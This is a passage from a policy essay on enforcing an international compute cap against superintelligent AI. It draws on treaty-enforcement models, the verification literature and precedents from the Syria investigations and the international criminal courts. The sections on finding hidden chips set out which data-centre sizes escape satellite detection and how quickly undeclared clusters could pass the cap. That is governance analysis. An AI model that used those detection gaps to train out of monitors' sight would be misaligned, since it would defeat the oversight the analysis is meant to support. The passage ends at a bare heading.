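The precedent may not apply to AI. In Maddux and Macdonald's forum, the historian Leopoldo Nuti objects that unruly allies were not the main cause of the collusion. He gives more weight to the Soviet Union reaching strategic parity with the United States and to its fear of a nuclear-armed Germany. If he is right, the superpowers cooperated because of a particular military balance, which AI may not reproduce. Macdonald asks whether China would collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did, and the Quincy Institute warns in a brief that great-power competition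 is now eroding the nuclear regime itself. Collusion is also aimed at third countries, so it gives neither great power a reason to accept the cap on its own training compute.

### Why a strict cap needs strong enforcement

Some scholars doubt that treaties need much enforcement. The "managerial" school, led by Abram and Antonia Chayes, holds that states usually keep their agreements, and that violations typically result from unclear wording, a lack of capacity or changed circumstances. Its members prefer consultation and technical help to punishment. They also distrust unilateral sanctions as a way to enforce a common rule, because only major powers can impose them.

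Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance with treaties is good but argue that it may reflect which treaties states choose to sign. They compare this to a school orchestra that has cut its rehearsals but may make no more mistakes than before, because it now chooses easier music. States likewise tend to avoid treaties that they expect someone to break.

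Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to lower them. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5% cut. A cut of about 37% requires the threat of permanent punishment, and no threat in the model can sustain a deeper cut.

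Their historical evidence mostly fits their argument. The SALT II arms treaty had little enforcement and let each side's nuclear arsenal grow by 50–70%. When governments made world trade rules more demanding in the 1990s, they also made retaliation nearly automatic and removed the accused state's veto. Downs and colleagues admit that some late Cold War treaties made deep cuts without much enforcement, but they question how much those treaties demanded of a collapsing Soviet Union.

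By this measure a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is very deep. The largest known training run is already about 500 times the cap, and with fivefold growth a year, the largest run would be more than 60,000 times the cap within three years. A fixed cap would therefore become harder to uphold each year.

Depth varies between signatories, however. A government that expects ASI to kill its citizens would not want to build it anyway, so it gives up little under the cap. A government that expects ASI to cure diseases and win wars gives up a great deal. Although both would have signed the same cap, other states would have to threaten the optimistic one with much larger penalties to make it comply.

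Many agreements rely on retaliation in kind, as when one country raises its tariffs because another did. This would work poorly for a compute cap, because a government that answered a forbidden training run with its own would create a second danger. Enforcers would have to punish the violator in some other way, such as through trade, finance or force, and doing so would hurt some enforcers more than others.

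The enforcing states may also have violated the cap themselves. Downs and colleagues report that the United States and Japan both exceeded limits in the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s. Two American aircraft carriers displaced nearly 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000, and one Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics limited its response to those it knew about or suspected.

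### Bargaining over unequal terms

States have to agree on a cap before they can enforce it, and its terms affect who will defend it later. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, modelled bargaining and enforcement together. Two states first hold out over which of two deals to adopt, and neither gets the benefits until one gives in. Once they adopt a deal, either can cheat for some time before the other notices. In the version he analyses, a state that detects cheating stops cooperating for good.

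A deal gives a share z of the benefits to state 1 and 1 − z to state 2. It holds if

r × Δ ≤ the smaller of ln[(a + c₁)/(a − z)] and ln[(a + c₂)/(a − (1 − z))]

Here r is the rate at which states discount the future, Δ is the time it takes to detect cheating, a is the gain from undetected cheating per unit of time, and c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per unit of time without cooperation. A deal is easier to enforce when states detect cheating faster and care more about the future.

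The division of benefits also affects whether the treaty holds. If a is 2 and both costs are 1 (again, invented numbers), a treaty that splits the benefits evenly holds as long as r × Δ is at most 0.69. If one state gets 90% of the benefits, the limit drops to 0.46, because the other state has less to lose by cheating. Inspectors would then have to detect violations in about a third less time for the treaty to hold.

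A latecomer to AI could well think a compute cap favors the leaders. The cap would stop the latecomer from training at scale after the leaders had built their models, and the MIRI draft would also give the vetoes to the United States and China. Fearon's model concerns a state's own compliance, but a government that gets little from a treaty also has little reason to enforce it against others.

A fairer deal may take a long time to reach, because states that expect an agreement to last gain more from good terms and so hold out longer for them. In Fearon's model, halving the discount rate doubles the expected delay. A cap meant to last for decades would encourage hard bargaining, and each proposal to lower the threshold could start it again. Governments that expect no enforcement have less reason to hold out. Fearon notes that they can agree to any terms without intending to observe them, so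 quick signatures would be weak evidence of commitment.

Fearon relies on punishment after the violation, as do Downs and colleagues. If a completed training run gave the violator overwhelming power, or produced a system that nobody could control, there might be no later chance to punish the violator, so the threat would have to work before the run finished.

### Different interests and different beliefs

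The three governments in the table could have the same interests and differ only in their beliefs. Suppose all of them put the loss from an uncontrolled ASI at 1,000. One thinks that a successful violation has a 1% chance of producing such a system, so its expected loss is 10. Another puts the chance at 10%, so its expected loss is 100. The third is certain, so its expected loss is the full 1,000.

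Governments that share beliefs can also enforce the cap differently because their interests differ. Two governments might both put L at 100 and still disagree about punishing a state that is an ally of one and a rival of the other. Punishing the violator might also hurt one government more than the other, because that government trades heavily with the violator or lies within range of its missiles.

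Differences in belief and differences in interest need different remedies. Shared research, joint testing of models or a frightening accident might bring governments' beliefs about the danger closer together. They would not help with a government that already accepts the danger but would lose an important export market by enforcing the cap. That government needs compensation, or an assurance that others will bear part of the cost.

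It can be hard to tell whether a government's enforcement reflects its beliefs about the risk or its other interests. A government that wants to protect an ally can claim to doubt the evidence, and one that wants to hurt a rival can claim to be alarmed. The best sign that a government believes what it says is probably that it halts its own companies at the threshold it enforces abroad, because doing so sets back its own industry.

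### Would a grave enough threat unite them?

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues for the bottom rows of the table. It claims that if states recognised ASI as a threat at least as serious as the Nazis, they would have to set aside their old rivalries. It compares the proposed treaty to a wartime coalition, in which enemies join forces against something worse, and notes that the Second World War at its peak cost the United States more than 40% of annual GDP.

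The arithmetic supports this up to a point. At an expected loss of 1,000, the private gains and losses of 8 hardly matter, but the result also depends on D and C. If the violator already has all the chips it needs, a sanction might lower its chance of success by only one percentage point. D × L would then be 10, and even the convinced government would go back to sparing its ally. It would also hold back if confronting a nuclear-armed state carried an expected cost of 500. Free-riding would continue too, because a government can be terrified of ASI and still hope that another government will take the risk.

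MIRI's essay presents as plausible a world in which either the United States or China is fairly confident that ASI would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to give it pause. Other states and companies range from supportive to hostile. If the doubtful power put its expected loss at 200, it would restrain an ally, since the benefit of 12 would exceed the downside of 5. It would not confront a nuclear-armed rival, because the benefit would be 28 and the downside 50, so that task would fall to the confident power alone.

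A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of MIRI's essay suggests a way around the difference in beliefs: governments could join the coalition without believing that ASI is uncontrollable, because even an ASI that obeyed its makers would terrify them if an opponent controlled it. This seems right, but joining for that reason would make enforcement more selective. Suppose the sceptical government expects a loss of 200 if a rival controls an obedient ASI and no loss if an ally does. Its expected loss from a rival's violation rises from 10 to about 208, while its expected loss from an ally's stays at 10, so only its incentive to stop the rival grows.

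The essay lists seven coalitions, from the Greek league against Persia to the campaign against ISIS. Athens and Sparta suspended their rivalry, Russia and Japan fought on the same side nine years after their war with each other, and Chinese Nationalists and Communists interrupted a civil war to resist Japan. These cases show that enemies can cooperate, and make great sacrifices to do so, without first settling their quarrels.

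But all seven examples are coalitions that formed. In the summer of 1939, Britain, France and the Soviet Union tried and failed to agree on an alliance against Hitler, and Stalin signed a pact with him instead. Churchill's welcome to the Soviet Union, which the essay quotes, came after Germany invaded it in June 1941. The United States entered the war that December, after Japan attacked it. In both cases, an attack settled whether the threat was real. With ASI, an equally convincing event might come too late for anyone to respond.

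Members of wartime alliances also kept pursuing their own interests after joining. Venice made a separate peace with the Ottomans in 1573, and Russia left the First World War in 1918 despite having promised not to. Nationalist troops attacked a Communist army in 1941 while both sides were supposed to be fighting Japan. In 2018 Turkey, a member of the coalition against ISIS, invaded an area held by Kurdish forces who were also fighting ISIS.

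MIRI acknowledges the objection that the ASI threat isn't clear, external or possible to defeat. It replies that the threat will become clearer with time, and that people can imagine a data centre full of artificial geniuses as a hostile foreign power. The first reply helps only if the warning signs appear before the dangerous system does. The second doesn't address who would own the data centre, and the owner might well be a member of the coalition. Athens could not hope to take over the Persian army by building one of its own, but a government might hope to build ASI and control it. The enforcers would therefore have to watch one another for signs of that temptation.

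A cap might also have to last much longer than these alliances did. The longest of the seven held for ten years, and MIRI thinks its agreement could be needed for decades. According to the essay, coalitions last only as long as the threat they face. A compute cap that worked would prevent the events that might keep governments afraid. After twenty quiet years, a government that had once put its expected loss at 1,000 might put it at 100, and would then have reason to start sparing its allies again.

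## Could the enforcing states agree on a violation in time to stop it?

A government willing to enforce the cap still has to establish that someone has broken it, and do so before the training run finishes. The time available depends on how many chips the violator has and how much computation a dangerous system needs. Other governments also have to believe the evidence, much of which would come from the violator's rivals.

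### The available evidence

Some of the evidence would come from the accused state itself, because most proposals would have governments declare their large data centres and what they use them for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the verifier two tasks, checking that declared computing is what the state claims and checking that there is no undeclared computing.

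They describe six largely independent sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features that log chip activity from inside the chips, taps on the network connections between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Satellite images and public records would supplement these.

Baker and colleagues think that any one of the six methods could verify compliance if states developed it fully. For now, a determined government could probably get around the technical methods, so a treaty signed soon would rely heavily on people. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but they work only if a violation requires many people and one of them is willing to report it. Intelligence agencies can investigate without the suspected state's consent, but other governments have trouble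 checking their findings.

The sources also prove different things. A trustworthy chip log could show how many operations a training run used, while a satellite image shows only a building and a sales record shows only that somebody bought chips. From outside, it is easier to show that a state has an undeclared data centre than that it has trained a model above 10²⁴ FLOP. Showing the data centre is enough to establish a violation under the MIRI draft, which forbids unregistered clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents. If a treaty limited only the training run, a government could admit to owning the data centre and deny having trained a model above the limit.

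### Finding hidden chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the technical work of enforcement into three problems. Verifiers must stop known facilities from breaking the rules, ensure that new chips go only to known facilities, and find the chips already elsewhere.

According to the paper, the first two problems should remain manageable even if a violation comes to need far fewer chips. Inspectors at a known facility can have the power cut as a last resort. A handful of companies make the chips and the equipment used to make them, so governments could track production or halt it. Finding hidden chips becomes impractical first, because smaller facilities are harder to tell from ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings to check. The paper cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

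Satellites reliably detect facilities above roughly 10 MW, enough power for about 10,000 H100-equivalents. This figure comes from a single open-source study, whose software found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the study shows detection is possible at that size but does not show that smaller sites are undetectable, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also warn that if a state tries to hide a facility, verifiers cannot rule out one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest of these would be difficult to hide.

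More chips can be traced through records to an owner than to a location. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the company that owns them. It traced only 15% to a specific facility, partly because it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but even a cluster a tenth that size would be a serious problem.

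### How long a violation takes

A training run of C operations on n chips takes

t = C / (n × r)

seconds, where r is the number of useful operations each chip performs per second. For an H100 working at 40% of its peak speed, r is about 4 × 10¹⁴.

| H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 495 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
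| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 700,000 (New Carlisle) | 1 hour | 10 hours | 4 days |

Suppose training a dangerous system takes 10²⁶ FLOP. Once a violator passes the cap, other states have to notice, agree and act before its training run reaches that scale. They would have more than nine months if the violator had 10,000 H100s, four weeks if it had 100,000, and four days if it had a site like New Carlisle. A low cap therefore gives them much less time to stop a state with many chips than one with few.

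The 10²⁶ figure is only illustrative. Grok 4 took about five times as much compute to train without becoming superintelligent, so a dangerous system probably needs more than that today. But the chips could be faster than the table assumes. Scher and colleagues assume lower-precision arithmetic when they estimate training costs. At that precision and half its peak speed, an H100 would perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which would cut every time in the table by 60%.

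Other states might get a head start if they noticed the violator buying chips or building a data centre. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) therefore applies breakout time to secret data centres and secret chip production as well as to training, and lists the length of each as an open research question. A party that withdraws openly already has its chips installed, so the table gives its entire breakout time.

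Even while everyone complies, breakout time also gets shorter if they keep building data centres. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two rivals, one of them six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it resumed two years later, it would need 5.74 months, because in the model its compute doubles every six months during the pause.

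The leader then has less time to respond, so deterring the follower takes more monitoring. In Gan's main example, after month 18.9 the monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worth making. Gan takes the countries' payoffs as given and calls the calibration illustrative, so the dates are not forecasts. But the plan that prompted the model, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a five-year pause, longer than the agreement lasts in any of these cases.

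### Better algorithms

Algorithmic progress shortens the time further, but nobody has measured its rate well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on a 2024 study that found compute requirements falling by a factor of two to six each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of six, with a range of one (no progress) to 50. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten, with an 80% interval of two to 50.

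MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) has the highest estimates, from 16× to 60× per year. It measures how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Its estimates therefore apply better to a violator copying a dangerous system that somebody has already built than to one building the first.

Epoch AI gives several reasons to distrust all such estimates. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy before they can reveal a long trend. Some calculations also assume that every developer has equally good software at any given time, and dropping that assumption could make one estimated rate up to nine times slower.

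The table below starts from a dangerous scale of 10²⁶ FLOP and a violator with 10,000 H100s.

| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Time to dangerous scale after 1 year | After 2 years | Years until dangerous scale equals the 10²⁴ cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 145 days | 72 days | 6.6 |
| 3 | 96 days | 32 days | 4.2 |
| 10 | 29 days | 3 days | 2.0 |
| 60 | 5 days | 2 hours | 1.1 |

After the date in the last column, a developer could train a dangerous system without breaking the cap, so there would be no violation to detect until governments lowered the cap. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that governments would eventually have to monitor smaller clusters too. If the dangerous scale fell to 10²² FLOP, a hundred H100s could reach it in three days, and a site of that size is far too small for satellites to find reliably.

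Some evidence suggests that small developers benefit less from algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency gains depend heavily on scale. An earlier study estimated a total gain of 22,000 times over a decade, but for models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP the gain may have been only about 20 times. A cap that kept every training run small might therefore slow the measured rate of progress. However, the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the MIRI cap, so applying their results to runs near the cap is a long extrapolation.

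The cap would probably not stop researchers from finding better algorithms. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that developers could have made half of them with no more than eight H100s.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, such as those in the MIRI draft. Even so, states would probably find these limits harder to enforce than limits on hardware. A government that refuses to open its military data centres to inspectors may also refuse to open its classified research programmes.

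Unused software improvements would also accumulate under a cap. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that delaying training runs without slowing software research can lead to a sudden burst of progress when training resumes. Lifland is writing about restraint by AI companies, but a state that broke a treaty after several years would have the same backlog to draw on.

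### Why governments would disagree about the evidence

The decision rule from the previous section assumed that the violation was certain. If p is the probability that the accusation is true, a government acts when

p × D × L + B > C

Using the same invented numbers, D is 0.1 and C is 5, and B is zero if the suspect is neither a friend nor a rival. The convinced government (L = 1,000) then acts once p exceeds 5%. The worried government (L = 100) waits until p exceeds 50%. The sceptical government (L = 10) does not act even with proof. If all three read the same report and put the chance of a violation at 30%, only the convinced government acts. The worried government can truthfully say that it needs more evidence, even though all three agree on the facts.

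Against a rival, where B is 8, all three would act even if p were zero. Other governments know this, so they will discount accusations from the suspect's rivals, who also have the most to gain from a false or exaggerated charge. Yet rivals are the states most likely to be watching, because they have the strongest motive to pay for satellites and recruit informants.

An accuser could answer these doubts by showing how it knows, but that might mean identifying an informant, who could go to prison, or revealing an intercepted channel, which the suspect would then stop using. If the accuser shares only its conclusions, other governments have to take them on trust, and the dispute over Iraq's weapons in 2003 gave them good reason not to. Some governments will therefore see less evidence than others and honestly arrive at a lower p.

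A government that is reluctant to act has an incentive to ask for another report or inspection, even when it doesn't expect to learn much. Each request may be reasonable, but the training run continues in the meantime. More information usually makes the case clearer, though the strongest evidence may arrive when little time is left to act on it.

Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses to ambiguous findings. The verifier could ask for clarification, investigate the suspicious site or staff more closely, and then seek more intrusive access than the rules normally allow. In an extreme case, it could demand that the suspected state switch off some or all of its AI clusters until the investigation ends. The enforcing states could also impose part of a penalty, so that a string of doubtful cases would not go unpunished.

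Switching off the clusters is the most useful of these when time is short, because the suspect then gains nothing from a slow investigation. But it would be expensive for an innocent state, and it works only on clusters the verifiers already know about. A run on 10,000 chips probably leaves time to try the milder steps first, but a run at a site like New Carlisle could reach 10²⁶ FLOP within the five days that the MIRI draft allows for an explanation.

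### Three inspections or seven

States can also fail to agree in advance on how much evidence they will need. Daley, in the online security-policy magazine War on the Rocks, points to the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a ban on all tests would have required inspecting suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven.

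Each number reflected a political judgement, rather than a seismological one, about how much uncertainty the government could accept, and the Soviet side had to weigh that against the risk of espionage. The two sides also disagreed over how to conduct the inspections and how to word the treaty. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Governments did not conclude a ban on all tests until 1996.

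Compute raises the same difficulty, because one data centre may run commercial products, permitted research and military work. A monitor checking the size of a training run might ask about the number of chips, network traffic and the workload. The answers could also reveal how quickly a state can mobilise computing power and which facilities support its armed forces. Better analysis would help inspectors detect violations, but it would also let them infer more from the same records, including those they had collected years earlier. Daley expects domestic opponents of an agreement to use any remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance.

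Daley prefers monitoring that separates proof of compliance from all other information and lets the inspected state check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. He concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a capable government. If it doesn't, states could copy the 1963 compromise and cover only what they can observe from outside. For compute, that might mean data centres above 10 MW. A state could then put 9,000 H100s in an uncovered site and pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three days.

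### The investigation in Syria

In Syria, a technical body did establish who was responsible for some chemical attacks. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) already had a mandate to determine whether chemical weapons had been used there, but not to identify who had used them. In August 2015 the UN Security Council, including Russia, the Syrian government's main ally, voted unanimously to create a joint UN-OPCW investigation to identify those responsible. By late 2016 the investigators had blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks and Islamic State for a mustard gas attack.

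On 4 April 2017, an attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base three days later, without waiting for the investigators. In late June, the OPCW confirmed that the attack had used sarin, a nerve agent. On 26 October, the joint investigation concluded that the Syrian government was responsible.

Russia had vetoed an extension of the mandate two days before the report came out, arguing that the Council should see the findings first. It then rejected the findings, partly because the investigators had not visited the town. In mid-November it vetoed two more extensions, the second of only 30 days, and the mandate expired.

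Russia supported the investigation when nobody knew whom the investigators would accuse, then ended it after they repeatedly accused a Russian ally. The evidence had limits, and a fair-minded government could have asked for more, but Russia closed the body that might have provided it.

Timing is as worrying for a compute cap as the veto. The finding on Khan Shaykhun came 205 days after the attack. In that time, 10,000 H100s could perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 70 times the MIRI cap, and 100,000 could exceed the estimate for Grok 4. The investigators in Syria were working in a war zone on an attack that was already over, so a late finding could still help hold someone responsible, but a late finding on a training run might come after the dangerous system existed.

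### The case for independent fact-finding

An international technical body could still reduce some of these disagreements. A government could give it a tip in confidence, and its inspectors could then check the site. If they found 10,000 undeclared chips, they could publish the count without revealing which government sent the tip or how it knew. Other states would no longer have to trust the accuser. In the decision rule, this would raise p, possibly from 30% to nearly 100%. The worried government would then act against a suspect that was neither friend nor rival, and it could no longer cite doubtful evidence as a reason to wait.

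Verifying a violation would make no difference to a government that doubts the danger, because inspectors could not settle that doubt by counting chips. Baker and colleagues note that even a reliable finding that a model used fewer than a given number of operations would not establish that the limit addressed the underlying risk.

The body would also need staff whom both sides trusted. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that rivals may struggle to agree on a third party. It suggests relying more on monitoring hardware, or on neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together. Either would leave fewer judgements to individual inspectors, but each government would still have to be confident that nobody had tampered with the equipment.

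After the joint investigation closed, the OPCW's member states got around the Russian veto by voting 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let the organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The decision needed a two-thirds majority, so no state could block it alone. In April 2020 the new team attributed three attacks in March 2017 to the Syrian air force. Even without a veto, the finding took three years. The members suspended Syria's voting rights a year after that.

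An AI inspectorate might notice a forbidden training run within hours at a declared data centre, where its staff and instruments would already be in place. At a hidden site, it would first need a government or a whistleblower to tell it where to look, and then the host state's permission to enter. If the host refused, other states would have to decide whether the refusal alone was enough evidence to act on.

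## What does the record of international criminal enforcement show?

An AI inspectorate that could find violations but not stop them would be in a similar position to the international criminal courts. These courts can issue arrest warrants but have no police, so they rely on states to make arrests. Antonio Cassese, the first president of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, called his tribunal a "giant without arms and legs" that needed state authorities as artificial limbs. Völkerrechtsblog, an international-law site, now applies the phrase to the International Criminal Court (ICC). States have arrested some suspects promptly and sheltered others, and the strength of the evidence rarely explains the difference.

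### The Yugoslavia tribunal

The UN Security Council created the tribunal in 1993, during the war in Bosnia. Many of its suspects lived in territory run by their own allies, and few of them reached The Hague in the first four years. The NATO troops who arrived after the Dayton peace agreement of 1995 were strong enough to arrest them. According to NATO (1997), the troops' mandate let them detain suspects "when encountered in the course of" their duties, but Human Rights Watch complained that commanders refused to order arrests. Tribunal investigators and a UN force in eastern Croatia, more lightly armed than NATO's, made the first arrest by international forces on 27 June 1997.

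Two weeks later, British troops went to Prijedor in Bosnia to arrest two men accused of complicity in genocide. They detained one, a hospital director, and killed the other, a former police chief, after he fired at them.

By then the Office of the High Representative, or OHR (1997), which oversaw the civilian side of the peace agreement, was calling the suspects' influence the main obstacle to carrying it out. Participants in a discussion summarised in *Dayton Implementation* agreed that the accords could not succeed unless the suspects faced justice. Commanders had feared that arrests would endanger the mission, but NATO governments wanted their troops to leave behind a lasting peace, and arrests now served that goal. The risk also looked small. RFE/RL reported that President Clinton approved the Prijedor operation for that reason, and no American soldiers took part in it.

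Even then, arrests were slow. Amnesty International (1997) calculated that NATO would need to make one every five and a half days to have the publicly named suspects in custody before its mandate was due to end the following June. Over eight years, the NATO force detained 28 people, or about one every fifteen weeks.

NATO had no troops to send after suspects in Serbia or Croatia, so the governments there had to be persuaded, mostly with financial incentives. Serbia handed over its former president, Slobodan Milošević, in June 2001, one day before a donors' conference that pledged about $1.3 billion. In March 2005 the EU postponed membership talks with Croatia because a wanted general, Ante Gotovina, was still free. In 2006 it suspended talks with Serbia over Ratko Mladić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb army. Serbia arrested Mladić in May 2011, after he had evaded capture for 16 years,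 and the last fugitive, Goran Hadžić, that July. According to the tribunal's website (ICTY), all 161 people it had indicted were then accounted for, though some had died before trial.

Serbia gave up the key suspects only after years of intense American and EU pressure, according to Buenos Aires Times' *After 24 years, world's longest running war crimes court gives final verdict*. It wanted to join the EU, and handing over the suspects had become one of the conditions. Its government could have complied without coming to care more about the victims.

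This was possible partly because the states sheltering the suspects were small and poor, and wanted something only the enforcing states could give them. No great power was willing to fight for the suspects, and the EU could hold out for years because Mladić no longer commanded an army.

### Warrants and arrests at the ICC

The ICC is a permanent court that opened in 2002 and has 125 member states. The United States, China, Russia and Israel have not joined. Members must arrest anyone under an ICC warrant who enters their territory, whatever office that person holds.

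The table combines the ICC's own counts, from *The Court Today* (2023 and 2024), with later figures from the University of Minnesota's *International Criminal Court* and The Straits Times' *What is the International Criminal Court?*

| Date | Warrants issued | Warrants carried out | Suspects at large |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 40 | 21 | 15 |
| June 2024 | 49 | 21 | 20 |
| Early 2026 | more than 60 | – | 32 |
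| October 2026 | 68 | – | – |

The judges had withdrawn seven of the 49 warrants because the suspects had died, and states had carried out half of the remaining 42. The number of suspects at large has risen since 2023 as the court has sought people with more powerful protectors, including President Putin of Russia and Prime Minister Netanyahu of Israel.

### Why some suspects stayed free

President Omar al-Bashir of Sudan was the first sitting head of state the court tried to arrest. After the first warrant in 2009, he visited Chad, Kenya, Djibouti, Malawi, Uganda and Jordan, all members of the court, and flew home each time. In June 2015, a South African court ordered the government to keep him in the country while it heard the case for arresting him, but the government let him leave from a military airfield. These governments had to go on dealing with Sudan, and the African Union had told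 its members not to cooperate with the warrant. The soldiers who overthrew al-Bashir in 2019 jailed him in Khartoum instead of sending him to The Hague.

Six Kenyans answered summonses over the violence that followed the 2007 election, so the court did not need to arrest them. Two of them, Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, were then elected president and deputy president in 2013. The prosecutor dropped the case against Kenyatta in December 2014, complaining that his government had withheld evidence. Judges ended Ruto's trial in 2016 because the evidence was too weak, and one of them blamed interference with witnesses. Both men denied the charges. A government that controls the records and the places where witnesses live can apparently defeat a case without hiding the suspects.

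Putin visited Mongolia, an ICC member, in September 2024, eighteen months after the court issued a warrant for him. Mongolia did not arrest him. It lies between Russia and China and buys nearly all its fuel from Russia, so an arrest could have been ruinous. In the decision rule introduced earlier, C, the cost of acting, was far too high. The court's judges ruled that Mongolia had broken its obligations, but no penalty followed.

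Hungary had much less to fear from Israel, but it did not arrest Netanyahu because its government liked him. According to National Herald's *ICC warrant against Netanyahu, Gallant mentions using starvation as weapon*, a Hungarian minister said in May 2024, before the judges had issued the warrant, that Hungary would not detain him. Netanyahu visited in April 2025, and Hungary announced that day that it would leave the court. Under the court's statute, a withdrawal takes effect only a year after formal notice, so Hungary was still bound to arrest him during the visit.

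Italy arrested Osama Elmasry Njeem, a Libyan prison official, in January 2025 but released him and flew him home within days. Parliamentarians for Global Action's *Key ICC Developments H1 2025* lists the case as a failure to cooperate with the International Criminal Court. Critics of the Italian government suspected that it was protecting its arrangements with Libyan forces to limit migration. Germany, also an EU member, arrested another Libyan prison official, Khaled El Hishri, that summer and surrendered him to the court.

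### The Duterte arrest

As president, Rodrigo Duterte withdrew the Philippines from the International Criminal Court in 2019, but the court kept jurisdiction over earlier killings. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., at first refused to cooperate with the investigation. Marcos had won office in alliance with Duterte's daughter Sara, who became vice-president. By early 2025 the two families were openly fighting, and the lower house of Congress had impeached Sara Duterte. On 11 March, four days after the court's judges issued a warrant, Philippine police arrested Rodrigo Duterte in Manila.

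The killings in the suspect's campaign against drugs had been public knowledge for years, but the government's private interest (the B in the decision rule) had changed sign because he was now a rival. This suggests that the victims' families got a court case partly because of a political feud, though it doesn't make the charges false or the arrest improper.

Duterte's trial opened on 30 November 2026, and Daily Maverick's *Ex-Philippine leader Duterte goes on trial at ICC* (2026) reports that a verdict is unlikely before 2028. He denies the charges.

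Senator Ronald dela Rosa, who led the national police under Duterte, has so far fared better. The court accuses him of acting jointly with Duterte. When agents tried to arrest him in the Senate in May 2026, the new Senate president placed him in "protective custody", according to Daily Tribune's *ICC unseals, confirms warrant vs Dela Rosa* (2026). Dela Rosa had just voted for him as Senate president. The Philippines thus treated two men accused over the same campaign in opposite ways, depending on who needed their political support.

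### Which conflicts reach the court

The Security Council can also give the ICC jurisdiction over a state that never joined. It did so for Darfur, in Sudan, in 2005, with the United States and China abstaining, and for Libya in 2011 by a unanimous vote. In May 2014 thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted to refer Syria, but Russia and China vetoed the referral. The alleged crimes in Syria were at least as grave, but Russia protected its government.

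Both successful referrals exempted personnel sent by other non-member states from the court's jurisdiction, a condition the United States had sought. The Council also did little after making the referrals. In December 2014 the prosecutor suspended most of her Darfur work, telling the Council that its inaction had left her unable to proceed. Parliamentarians for Global Action reports that in January 2026 a deputy prosecutor was still asking the Council for help in carrying out the Darfur warrants.

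### When powerful states turn on the court

The United States supported the International Criminal Court's investigations in Darfur and Uganda but has always opposed its jurisdiction over Americans. After the court issued a warrant for Netanyahu, the White House's *Imposing Sanctions on the International Criminal Court* (2025) authorised sanctions on court officials. On 9 October 2026 the United States extended the sanctions from 17 named people to the whole court.

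The new US sanctions cut the International Criminal Court off from American banks, technology companies and dollars. But a temporary licence lets most dealings continue for 180 days so that member states can show "meaningful progress" on American concerns, according to Tulsa Today's *International Criminal Court Sanctions* (2026), which reproduces the State Department's terms. The sanctions will probably disrupt pay, witness protection and investigations abroad, according to Gulf News' *US sanctions on ICC*.

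Eight American allies, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, jointly objected to the U.S. sanctions on the International Criminal Court. The EU could also forbid European companies to comply with the sanctions, a step the Dutch foreign minister has called the "nuclear option", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (2026). Venezuela and Chad have left the court this year. UA.News' *Russia is demanding that the Netherlands extradite the ICC officials* reports that a Moscow court sentenced nine of the ICC's staff in their absence to between 3.5 and 15 years in prison. *Duterte at the ICC* (Anderson, 2026) calls the member states' meeting in The Hague in early December the most critical such meeting in the court's history.

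An agency policing a compute cap would be exposed in the same way. It would probably depend on American cloud services, satellite companies and banks, and a finding against an American laboratory could put its access to all of them at risk.

### Britain and the slave trade

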